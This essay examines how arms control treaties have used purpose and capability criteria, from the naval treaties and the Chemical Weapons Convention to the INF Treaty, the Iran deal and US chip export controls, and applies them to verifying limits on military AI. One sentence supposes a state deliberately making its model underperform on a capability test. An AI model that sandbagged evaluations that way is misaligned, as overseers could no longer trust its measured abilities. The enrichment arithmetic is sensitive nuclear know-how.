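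B can also judge A's purpose by the size of its effort. In 1939 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, observed that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more arms if its aims were defensive. B might ask the same about a data centre far larger than network repair and image analysis require. A can answer more easily than Germany could, because it can say that the spare capacity serves businesses and hospitals, which may well be true. Jervis warns that such inferences often go wrong, since states tend to underestimate how threatening they look to others and so misread how others react.

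### Defences that do little for an attacker

The best reply is that "defence" covers very different activities, some of which should worry nobody. When delegates at the disarmament conferences between the world wars argued that any weapon could be used for attack or defence, the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, answered that practical people could still recognise clear cases of each without a precise dividing line. Jervis largely agrees. Hardened missile silos are defensive because they make a surprise attack on their owner less attractive and don't help the owner launch one.

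Patching one's own systems probably also helps defense without helping attack. The same is true of using formally verified code, which comes with a mathematical proof, checkable by computer, that it does what its specification requires. A proof that A's server software is free of a certain kind of flaw gives A no way into B's server. If both states rebuilt their critical software this way, it would become harder for anyone to attack, and each state could more easily tolerate the other's work. AI may help by writing the code and the proofs, which take experts a great deal of effort.

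This reassurance has limits. A proof covers only what the specification covers, so an attacker can still get in with a stolen password. A failed proof may also point to a real flaw, and if B runs the same software, A has learned of a weakness in B's systems. A can learn of such a weakness, too, when its agents find a flaw in a widely used operating system. A can then repair only its own machines and keep the flaw secret for later use, or tell the software's maker, who will repair everyone's.

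The bigger difficulty is that B fears the model itself. Pruet and colleagues observed that abilities in mathematics and coding tend to improve together, so a model that is good at proving programs correct is likely to be good at finding bugs too. A could use a smaller model trained only to write proofs, if one were good enough, but it would give up the general model's other uses.

But if both states depend on the same open-source software, A could publish its repairs and proofs. B could then check the proofs on its own computers and install the repaired version without having to trust A's claims about its model.

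## What makes a military restriction verifiable between rivals

Verification means gathering evidence that another party is keeping to a rule. Its difficulty depends on how much the verifier needs to see and what else it would see in the process. If State A publishes a software repair with its proof, State B can check both without learning any of A's secrets. Few other assurances are this easy to provide. To find out whether A's agents are doing only network defence, B would have to inspect the agents, the networks or the chips, and A has good reasons to hide all of them.

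### The price of letting inspectors in

Rivals could in principle negotiate the balance of power that their arms race would produce and save the money, but they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that a state can remove a rival's fear of secret cheating by giving the rival enough access to its territory. States are deterred from doing so because the same access shows the rival where they are weak. For example, inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned missiles also learn the layout of the base.

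Coe and Vaynman put the argument into a model with one state that might arm and another that watches it. If A is the state that might arm, each round of secret work costs it k and succeeds with probability λ. If the work fails in that round, B notices the attempt with probability τ. A will keep to an agreement without inspections when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. W is what A could get once it had the new weapon, V is what A gets if the agreement collapses, and δ is a number below one that discounts the future. The left-hand side is what A stands to lose. S is the saving the agreement creates, which B can pass on to A as a reward. A loses it if B notices the attempt to cheat or the weapon appears.

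As an invented example, suppose k is 1, S is 10 and W − V is 40, and ignore the discount. If each round of work has a 10% chance of success, B must notice at least 22% of the unsuccessful attempts to deter A. If the chance is 20%, B must notice about 63%. A weapon that a state can acquire quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring, which is a problem for restrictions on military AI because the field moves so fast.

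Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. If B's satellites and spies can meet it, the two states can make an agreement without inspections. If they can't, A has to give B more access. But the more B learns, the better it would do in a war or an arms race, and beyond some point it would gain more by exploiting what it knows than by keeping the agreement. This ceiling on access is the security requirement. When the minimum is higher than the ceiling, no agreement is possible. If inspections revealed whether A was complying and nothing else, a deal would always be possible in the model, however strong the temptation to cheat. Each side would be as strong as it would have been without the deal, and both would save the cost of arming.

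Coe and Vaynman's arms control model assumes that the monitoring state never mistakes innocent work for cheating. They say a modest rate of false alarms would change little, but agreement gets harder as the rate rises. The rate could be high for AI, since one AI model can do permitted and forbidden work on the same chips.

Iraq shows how the trade-off can prevent a deal that would have suited both sides. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors, which most senior American officials took as a sign of guilt. But the office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein. The CIA was helping his domestic opponents to overthrow him and had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspections thorough enough to clear Saddam would have helped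 his enemies to kill him. Captured recordings of his meetings support this explanation for the obstruction.

The trade-off isn't fixed, though. In the first talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal either. In the second round, the Americans asked for access to a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. The two governments signed a treaty in 1987, after narrowing what inspectors had to determine and accepting that some cheating might go undetected. New START, the last binding arrangement for transparency between American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 (Rakotoarimanga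 2026, *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*).

### Distinguishability and integration

Coe and Vaynman observe that the trade-off is worse for weapons that resemble civilian goods or are kept alongside other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) build a theory on these two features in *Dual Use Deception*. They argue that calling a technology "dual use" explains little, because nearly all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that the important question is how those uses relate.

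Distinguishability, in their sense, is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. They judge it by four attributes:

- **Physical characteristics.** A warship is large and looks different from a cargo ship, while many germs with both peaceful and lethal uses are microscopic.
- **Development pathways.** The military and civilian versions may need the same equipment and methods, or different ones.
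- **Deployment patterns.** In the 1970s space rockets stood on open launch pads, whereas nuclear missiles sat in underground silos on isolated ranges.
- **Conversion speed.** If a state needs years to turn a civilian asset into a weapon, its rivals have years in which to notice.

Nuclear technology scores badly on all four. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, a civilian programme completes most of the steps towards a weapon, and a country with a large stock of fissile material could complete the rest quickly. American intelligence analysts wrote in 1963 that the early stages of the plutonium route were "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". When distinguishability is low, B has to look harder for violations, either with its own spies and satellites or through inspections.

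Integration is how widely a technology has spread through a state's forces and economy. It depends on the technology's range of uses and its marginal cost, since cheaper technologies spread further. Integration determines how much an inspection reveals. An inspector who examines one type of drone may learn the weak points of others that share its parts, and will see whatever else the owner keeps in the same hangar. If the technology also has civilian uses, inspections add the risk of industrial espionage.

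Nuclear technology has low integration, and Vaynman and Volpe think this explains why so many states let inspectors in. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal nuclear know-how. They did not mention any danger to the country's other defences, and they saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany had no bomb.

The two dimensions produce four zones, which Vaynman and Volpe test on 24 armament technologies from the modern era. Some technologies changed character over time, so there are 29 episodes in all.

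| Zone | Kind of technology | What the theory expects | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Distinguishable, little integrated | Best prospects for agreement | Agreements in both episodes: space systems before 1970 and long-range rockets after it |
| Detection constraint | Indistinguishable, little integrated | Agreements on a narrow range of activities, often with intrusive inspections | Agreements in three of six, including nuclear and chemical weapons |
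| Disclosure constraint | Distinguishable, highly integrated | Agreements that rely on each side's own intelligence or on restricted inspections | Agreements in all 16, though the victors of a war imposed three of them |
| Dead zone | Indistinguishable, highly integrated | Agreements fail | One agreement in five, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol |

Vaynman and Volpe rate the support for their theory as strong in 23 episodes, moderate in one and neutral in five, with none contradicting it. This is impressive, but they chose the categories and graded both the technologies and the outcomes. Only five technologies fall in the dead zone, and for one of these, the motor vehicle, they record no agreements or attempts to reach one. They also deliberately set politics aside to isolate the effect of technology. Vaynman's later book, as summarised in New Books Network's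 *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that a change of leader or domestic unrest can itself make arms control possible.

### Battleships and anti-satellite weapons

The naval treaties that the great powers signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 capped the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers and limited the size and design of smaller warships. Neither treaty provided for inspections. A warship had armour, large guns and powerful engines that a merchant ship lacked, and shipyards built it by a different process. Capital ships also took years to finish, usually in the open. In 1932 the British Admiralty thought inspections of ship numbers and gun sizes were "clearly unnecessary". Spies would miss a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty didn't think a small excess mattered.

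The same governments failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces. The Admiralty had been confident, but here Britain was embarrassed that its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. If inspectors had revealed this, France would have doubted Britain's promise to help against a German attack. The naval limits restrained competition in large warships until the mid-1930s, when Germany and Japan abandoned them for political reasons that better verification would not have changed.

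In their data, Vaynman and Volpe class fixed-wing aircraft as highly distinguishable throughout the period from 1903 to 2020, but Coe and Vaynman quote British and American officials of the 1920s who could not say where the commercial aircraft industry ended and military production began. Both may be right, since a finished bomber may be easy to recognise even if the factory that built it is not. If so, the zone that AI or any other technology falls in depends partly on whether the rule limits the finished weapon or the means of making it.

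Space technology moved from the best zone for verification to the worst. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the superpowers agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The treaty had no verification provisions, and American officials believed that their intelligence agencies could tell an armed satellite from a scientific one. During the 1970s satellites took on many more military and commercial jobs, and spacecraft became able to manoeuvre and dock, which they could do either to repair a satellite or to wreck it.

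American and Soviet negotiators tried to ban anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. In the first talks, the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans answered that they would never use the Shuttle as a weapon, but struggled to devise a way for the Soviets to check. In AI debate terms, the Americans were applying a purpose criterion and the Soviets a capability criterion. The Reagan administration argued in a 1984 report that a comprehensive ban could not be verified because systems built for other missions could attack satellites, and that the inspections that might help would disclose too much about American forces.

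Bad relations can't fully explain the failure of the anti-satellite talks. The superpowers signed the SALT II treaty on ballistic missiles in June 1979, while those talks were stalling, and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles during the last round of talks. Still, Vaynman and Volpe rely largely on what American officials wrote, and a government that dislikes a ban for other reasons may use verification as an excuse to reject it.

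### Whether AI belongs in the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that controls on military AI will face "insurmountable challenges". They expect military AI systems to look just like civilian ones, with any sign of their use hidden in source code. Inspectors would need access to the systems' inner workings, which states would refuse because AI is spreading through every part of the economy and the armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe suggest managing behaviour instead. The Center for New American Security's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* expects arms control for military AI to be difficult but possible in some cases under the right conditions.

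The data don't fully support the verdict. The 24 technologies are all weapons, or platforms that carry weapons. An online appendix by Vaynman and Volpe explains that they left out technologies that merely enable or improve weapons, such as electricity and satellite navigation. They describe AI as an enabling technology, so their rules would have excluded it. They had a fair reason for the exclusion, since states gain little from limiting such technologies and seldom try, so counting the absence of agreements would have unfairly favored the theory. But it means that no case in the data closely resembles a general-purpose model that rivals badly want to limit.

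They also draw the line between military and civilian use, which is not where B needs it. B might tolerate A's network defence, which is military, and fear a private company's work on AI systems that design their successors, which looks civilian. The four attributes still help if one asks how easily an observer can tell a tolerated use from a destabilising one. A's jobs do badly on three of the attributes, because they share chips and weights and A can switch between them quickly. Deployment helps a little more, because agents that patch networks need access to those networks and image readers need a supply of photographs, but B can't see these connections from outside.

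Separating one military use from another is probably harder than separating military from civilian use, because inspectors have to work inside military sites. After the First World War, Allied inspectors in Germany were told to distinguish general machinery from machinery intended for war production. The Allies had beaten Germany and could send inspectors back repeatedly and without warning, but one firm still made artillery under the guise of railway work. British and French officials thought the supervision had worked overall. Iran had not been defeated in a war when it made its nuclear deal with the United States, and it accepted less. It opened its reactors and centrifuge plants to thorough monitoring but, as Coe and Vaynman describe it, not its military bases. A purpose rule for military AI would require access to the places that states are least willing to open.

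A rule about hardware has better prospects for verification. Vaynman and Volpe were considering algorithms, which have no physical form. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, points out in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that a cluster of thousands of advanced chips is a physical industrial installation that needs power, cooling and networking and depends on a supply chain with few suppliers. He places such clusters "uneasily between" missile silos, which are large and fixed, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer or a biological weapon. The appendix to *Dual Use Deception* classes high-performance computers with the hard cases, as indistinguishable and highly integrated. These judgements are compatible because B can see A's cluster without seeing the work it does.

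A capability rule based on computing power relies more on what B can see. If the rule limits every large training run, B doesn't have to find out whether a run is for medicine or for missiles. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility for the interwar period. The great powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, civilian as well as military, and avoided having to tell the two apart, but this would have done ruinous damage to their economies if civilians valued vehicles highly. A broad limit on AI training would likewise make verification easier by restricting civilian uses along with military ones.

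Such a rule would move AI out of the dead zone and closer to the position of warships, which spies could count but whose owners didn't want inspectors aboard. It is uncertain how close, because B couldn't tell from a cluster's size how much of it A had used for a single run, and A could split a run between sites. B would therefore still want records from inside the facilities, and a monitor who saw them might learn how fast A can mobilise computing power and which facilities do secret work.

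### What a piece of evidence is worth

Verification seldom produces certainty, so it helps to work out how much a piece of evidence should change B's mind. Suppose, for illustration, that B thinks there is a 10% chance that A is breaking the rule, which is odds of 1 to 9. To update those odds, B multiplies them by the probability of seeing the evidence if A were cheating, divided by the probability of seeing it if A were complying.

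If the evidence is 1.2 times as likely under cheating as under compliance, the odds become 1.2 to 9 and B's suspicion rises from 10% to about 12%. If it is 20 times as likely, the odds become 20 to 9 and the suspicion rises to about 69%.

A purpose rule tends to give B the weaker kind of evidence. B might learn that A's data centre is busy at night, or that A has hired specialists in satellite imagery. Both are nearly as likely if A only defends its networks and studies photographs, as it claims, as they are if A is breaking the rule. B would need 17 such clues, all independent, to match a single clue with a likelihood ratio of 20, and clues about one data centre are rarely independent.

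Under a capability rule, B is more likely than under a purpose rule to find evidence that a compliant state would hardly ever produce, such as a large computing cluster missing from A's declaration or records of a training run far above the limit. But a defector's logs of an attack on B's networks would be strong evidence that A had broken a purpose rule. And if A's model scores just below the permitted level on a test, that is only weak evidence that A is complying with a capability rule, because A may have made the model underperform on purpose.

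American officials treated Saddam's obstruction of weapons inspectors as strong evidence of hidden weapons. But a ruler who had no weapons and only wanted to keep his whereabouts secret would have obstructed them too, so the obstruction was probably not much more likely if he had weapons than if he didn't. B should be careful not to overrate the same kind of evidence if A turns inspectors away from a military data centre.

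The same arithmetic applies when B looks and finds nothing. Suppose a strong sign would turn up in 40% of the cases in which A cheats and in 2% of those in which it complies. If B searches and doesn't find the sign, its estimate of the chance that A is cheating falls from 10% to about 6%. If the sign is weak, turning up in 60% of the cases in which A cheats and 50% of those in which it complies, the estimate falls only to about 8%. A therefore has little chance of showing that it complies with a purpose rule, since the signs are weak.

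Even strong evidence can leave B with serious doubts. If the probability of a violation is 69%, there is still almost one chance in three that A has done nothing wrong, which matters a great deal if B plans to respond with sabotage. Under a capability rule, B also learns only that A has broken the limit, and may still not know what A wants the model for.

### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

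*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) explains why better sensors may not solve the verification problem. Satellites that B can use to monitor A without A's permission do help, since an agreement that relies on them exposes nothing B couldn't already see. Tools that need A's consent help if A can control what they collect and B can demonstrate that it has collected nothing more, as with a camera built to work only at a fixed, coarse resolution. A tool that collects more than is needed to check the rule may make A less willing to sign.

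Daley argues that AI makes the problem worse, because AI would be the subject of the agreement, a means of checking it and a means of evading it. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. Even limited records, such as a series of reports on chip use, might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computing is. The monitoring country could store the data and analyse it again years later with a stronger model, so the monitored country has to allow for what its rival might infer in the future as well as now.

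He derives a loop from this. Fear of spying leads A to share less data, which leaves B less sure that A is complying. Opponents of the agreement within B cite this doubt to demand stricter checks, which are more intrusive and increase A's fear of spying.

Daley's proposed remedy is a design requirement he calls filterability. The monitoring system must separate information about whether a state is complying from everything else it could reveal, and that state must be able to verify what the system collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they happen to see would not be enough. Daley would also limit how long anyone may keep the data, and test how much information leaks when a rival asks repeated questions or combines the answers with other sources. He admits that it is conjecture whether such a system would hold up against a determined state. He cites work that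 measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, which cover much less than a whole treaty would require.

The loop is an argument about incentives, and Daley doesn't show that a full loop has ever occurred. In the missile talks of the 1980s, by contrast, the negotiators asked for less access and reached an agreement. Daley's proposal also depends on both governments wanting early warning of each other's progress. If the government that is ahead expects a short lead in AI to become permanent, it has no reason to give warning, even through a filter.

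His last point is that what counts as "adequate" verification depends partly on how much doubt a government will accept. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Scientific evidence could narrow the range of reasonable numbers, but it could not settle the choice between three and seven. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

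Opponents of a complete ban on nuclear tests had a real technical concern, because a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large enough underground cavity. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley describes how critics assumed the conditions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining risk as a reason to reject the ban, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be to hide a test this way. He expects the same dispute over AI. Governments would have to decide how large a secret training run they must be able to detect, with what probability and how soon, and a politician who wanted no agreement could always describe another way to cheat.

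Daley proposes that experts from both sides test the monitoring methods together before their governments fix their positions. The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent by developing and testing methods later used in the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That work took two decades, and Daley thinks an AI version would need short cycles that the parties could keep revising.

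## How arms treaties and export controls have used each criterion

Some of the weapons rules that governments have agreed on permit a technology for certain purposes, while others limit what a weapon can do, whatever its purpose. Vaynman and Volpe asked which technologies lend themselves to agreement. What happened after governments signed is a better guide to how well each criterion holds up when a state wants to evade it.

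### Chemical weapons and the test of types and quantities

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, restricts toxic chemicals by purpose because industry and medicine depend on them. Chlorine purifies water, and nitrogen mustard, a blister agent, became one of the first cancer drugs. The Convention's general purpose criterion, in Article II, allows toxic chemicals for purposes such as industry, medicine, protection against chemical attack and domestic riot control, as long as the "types and quantities" are consistent with those purposes.

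The added condition gives inspectors with access to a stock something to measure, since they cannot observe a government's intentions. A government can claim that any stock of nitrogen mustard is for cancer patients, but hospitals need very little of it, so a hundred tonnes would have no medical explanation.

An annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention sets quantity limits. Schedule 1 lists nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with hardly any peaceful use. A state may hold at most one tonne of these in total, and it must make most of what it needs in a single small plant whose reaction vessels hold no more than 100 litres each. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used to make both ballpoint-pen ink and mustard gas. A plant that handles more than one tonne of it a year must declare it, and a plant that handles more than ten tonnes is open to routine inspection.

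Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compare a plant's records with its equipment and stocks, and can take samples. They can also set their analytical instruments to report only whether a listed chemical is present, which keeps the company's other products secret. Daley wants the same kind of filter for AI.

Member states have destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons under OPCW supervision. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stockpiles in July 2023. The convention has done worse with stocks that governments didn't declare. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes, but OPCW investigators concluded that its air force later dropped sarin and chlorine on Syrian towns. Chlorine isn't on any of the schedules, so the chlorine attacks were violations only because of the general purpose criterion, and the investigators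 could establish the purpose because the chlorine had already been used on people.

The treaty is also weak at controlling small amounts. In 2018 Britain accused Russia of using a Novichok nerve agent against a former spy in Salisbury. Russia, which had destroyed the last of its declared stock a few months earlier, denied it. A laboratory could keep enough nerve agent for a murder as part of protective research without exceeding any limit. Any member may demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, but none has ever done so.

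### Biological weapons and the exemption for protective work

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had already used almost the same formula. Article I bans microbes and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification "for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The formula worked far less well for germs, because a state with a small seed culture and some fermenters can grow a large stock when it wants one, so a small stock today is little reassurance. The convention sets no numerical limits and has no inspectors. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

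The Soviet Union, one of three governments that held the treaty's official copies, expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made vaccines and medicines. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes an enterprise that employed tens of thousands of people.

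The clearest evidence came from an accident in the city of Sverdlovsk, where at least 66 people died of anthrax in April 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory and said so publicly in 1980. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), by Matthew Meselson and colleagues, showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the day the germs escaped, and that farm animals had died further along the same line. President Boris Yeltsin had already admitted the military's responsibility in 1992.

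Access to suspect sites was of limited help in judging their purpose. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989, and in January 1991 American and British experts toured four Biopreparat sites. They saw large fermenters and chambers for testing airborne germs. Their hosts said the work was for vaccines and defence. The visitors could not easily refute this on the spot, because testing a vaccine against airborne plague also requires making plague airborne.

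The exemption also caused problems for the United States. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercially available equipment. Officials called both projects protective because their aim was to understand the threat. Some arms control lawyers replied that the convention bans any device designed to deliver germs in war, even if it is built for protective purposes.

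Two months earlier, the United States had rejected a draft protocol that would have added declarations and visits. American negotiators argued that the visits would miss a determined cheat and would also expose the secrets of biodefence laboratories and drug companies. This is the dilemma Coe and Vaynman describe, in which inspectors get too little access to catch cheating but enough to expose secrets.

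### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's missiles. It restricted large radars as well as interceptors. Interceptors are useless without these radars, which take years to build, so building them would reveal a forbidden nationwide defence well before it was finished. Article VI required any new radar for early warning of missile attack to stand on the edge of the country and face outwards, where it would be badly placed to guide interceptors over the interior.

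An agreed statement attached to the treaty added a capability limit. Outside the permitted places, neither party could deploy a phased-array radar (one that steers its beam electronically) if its average power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres exceeded three million. The limit also depended on purpose, because it exempted radars used to track objects in space or to verify arms control agreements.

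In 1983 American satellites photographed a large phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. It was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking satellites.

The Americans could test this claim without seeing any documents. The building closely resembled the early-warning radar at Pechora. Its antenna pointed towards the horizon in a direction where Soviet warning coverage had a gap, and a radar with that position and tilt would have had a poor view of many satellites. In 1987 the Soviet government let American congressmen tour and photograph the unfinished site. The visitors doubted that it was meant to direct interceptors in a war, because the building was not hardened against nuclear blast.

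Construction stopped that year. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his parliament that the radar was a plain violation of the treaty, and the government took it down. Soviet officials later explained that the military had chosen the inland site because it was cheaper than building in the far north.

The physical evidence discredited the stated purpose, but a Soviet admission took six years and a change of leadership. The Soviet Union also complained that the United States was installing modern phased-array radars outside its own territory, in Greenland and Britain. The United States replied that the treaty allowed these improvements to old radars. The congressmen's doubts were reasonable, since the Soviet radar was probably a badly placed warning station and not the start of a national missile defence. The rule about location let the United States establish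 a breach without proving that the Soviet Union was starting such a defence.

### A ban on missiles by range

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 used a capability criterion. It banned the United States and the Soviet Union from possessing or flight-testing ground-launched ballistic or cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether the warheads were nuclear or conventional.

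Range is easier to establish than purpose, but it still has to be defined. Article VII of the INF Treaty defined a new ballistic missile's range as the greatest distance to which its owner had tested it, which the other side could often observe. It defined a new cruise missile's range as the distance the missile could fly in its standard mode before running out of fuel. That is harder to observe, since the owner can end a test early.

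The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty by 1991, 1,846 of them Soviet. Inspectors counted the missiles, watched their destruction and made short-notice visits to former bases. They also continuously monitored a plant at Votkinsk, Russia, which made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked like that of the banned SS-20. The inspection rights expired in 2001, after 13 years.

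The treaty's later failure involved an exemption that allowed a state to test a cruise missile from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, said Russia had flown the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test might have looked lawful by itself, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

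Russia said that the 9M729 missile could fly only 480 kilometres, and in January 2019 it displayed the missile's container and launcher. American officials did not attend, arguing that nobody can determine a missile's range by looking at its container. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty that August.

Evasion was only one reason the United States left the INF Treaty. China had never joined, and it had built a large force of missiles in the range the treaty banned. American planners wanted conventional missiles of the same kind in Asia, which the treaty also forbade. The United States tested one sixteen days after withdrawing. The ban was easier to verify because it applied whatever the missiles were for, but giving up every use of them became a greater disadvantage as other countries' arsenals grew.

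### Nuclear material and the Iran agreement

The history of nuclear energy allows a closer comparison, because governments have applied both kinds of rule to the same technology. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and accept safeguards to show that they do no more. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) make no attempt to read a government's mind. They do accounts. For each part of a plant they calculate

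missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg, ships out 45 kg and ends with 104 kg, then 1 kg is missing. The IAEA compares losses with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed to make a first bomb, which it sets at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It aims to detect the loss of 8 kg of separated plutonium within about a month.

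The standard safeguards agreement covers diversion of nuclear material to weapons or to "purposes unknown", so the IAEA doesn't have to prove where missing material went. It can apply a rule about purpose by checking whether all the material is accounted for, and the state must explain any shortfall.

The method has limits. If a large plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are uncertain by 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore adds cameras, seals and frequent checks. The accounts also cover only what a state has declared. Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear site at Tuwaitha without learning of secret weapons work in neighbouring buildings. The Additional Protocol of 1997 gives the IAEA wider access in states that accept it.

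Traces can reveal a false account, however. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. Chemical analysis of samples from the plant indicated that it had done so several times over several years. North Korea refused the inspections that might have settled the matter, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

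A little-known military exemption in IAEA safeguards agreements lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use other than weapons, such as fuel for a submarine reactor. No state had used it by 2025, although Australia and Brazil, which both want nuclear-powered submarines, were discussing arrangements with the IAEA. The exemption worries safeguards experts because the material would no longer be accounted for once it passed to the armed forces, submarines are secret, and their reactors may run on uranium enriched enough for a bomb.

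The Iran agreement of 2015 added capability limits, because accounting alone would not have left other governments enough time to react. Iran could have declared all its material, complied with safeguards and then expelled the inspectors when it was weeks from a bomb. The figures that mattered were these:

| | Before the agreement | Under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | about 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 enriching uranium |
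| Highest enrichment | nearly 20% until 2014 | 3.67% for 15 years |
| Stockpile of enriched uranium | about 10 tonnes | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas for 15 years, equal to about 203 kg of uranium |
| Official estimate of time to enough uranium for one bomb | two to three months | at least a year, for at least ten years |

One can reconstruct the last row. Natural uranium is 0.7% uranium-235, and a bomb typically uses about 90%. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. To turn F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste takes

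P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (1 − 2x) ln[(1 − x)/x]

and p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. If the waste is 0.3%, one kilogram of 90% uranium takes about 193 units from natural uranium. Most of that work comes early. Uranium at 3.67% has already had about 64% of it, uranium at 20% about 90%, and uranium at 60% about 98%.

A bomb's worth of uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. Iran's oldest type of centrifuge produced perhaps 0.9 separative work units (SWU) a year, so the 5,060 allowed under the 2015 nuclear agreement produced about 4,550. Iran would have needed about 4,400 SWU to make a bomb's worth from its permitted stockpile and then natural uranium, which would have taken a little under 12 months. Before the agreement, it had plenty of low-enriched uranium and needed only about 1,900 SWU, which its roughly 10,000 running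 centrifuges could have produced in two and a half months. The calculation leaves out the time to reconnect centrifuges and build the weapon, but it agrees well with the official estimates.

The agreement therefore lengthened the conversion time. Inspectors could check each limit by counting centrifuges and by weighing and sampling gas. Their measurements were precise enough for them to report in 2016 that Iran had twice slightly exceeded its 130-tonne limit on heavy water.

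Section T of the agreement was closer to a pure purpose rule. It barred Iran from running computer simulations of nuclear explosive devices, among other work useful for designing a bomb. Such simulations run on ordinary machines and produce no material that inspectors could weigh. In 2017 the IAEA's head, Yukiya Amano, said his agency had only limited tools to verify this section, and Russia disputed that verifying it was the agency's job.

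The IAEA reported that Iran was keeping to the caps until President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored sanctions. He objected, among other things, that the caps would expire and that the agreement did not cover missiles. Iran began exceeding the caps in 2019, reached 60% enrichment in 2021 and had about 440 kg at that level by June 2025, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants that month. European governments brought back UN sanctions in September, Iran declared the agreement over in October, and in November the IAEA reported that it could no longer keep track of the stockpile.

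The agreement collapsed even though its caps were verifiable to the end. Washington could confirm that Iran was complying, but a new president did not think the bargain was worth keeping.

### American controls on AI chips and models

Export controls are one state's rules about what its companies may sell, so no rival has to agree to them. The United States combines both criteria in its controls on AI chips, which began in October 2022. Under the current policy, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials presume they will refuse a licence for China if a chip exceeds either 21,000 points of total processing performance or 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. They decide case by case on chips below both limits. Nvidia's H200 falls below both limits, so it became available to Chinese buyers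 under a policy that, according to JD Supra, gives the US government a 25% fee on sales.

Before one of these permitted chips can be licensed for export, an independent American laboratory must test the performance of a sample from each batch. Shipments to China can't exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. The exporter must also certify that the sale doesn't breach the controls on military uses and users, and that the buyer will screen its own customers. The laboratory can check a chip's speed before it leaves the country, but no similar test exists for what the buyer will do with it.

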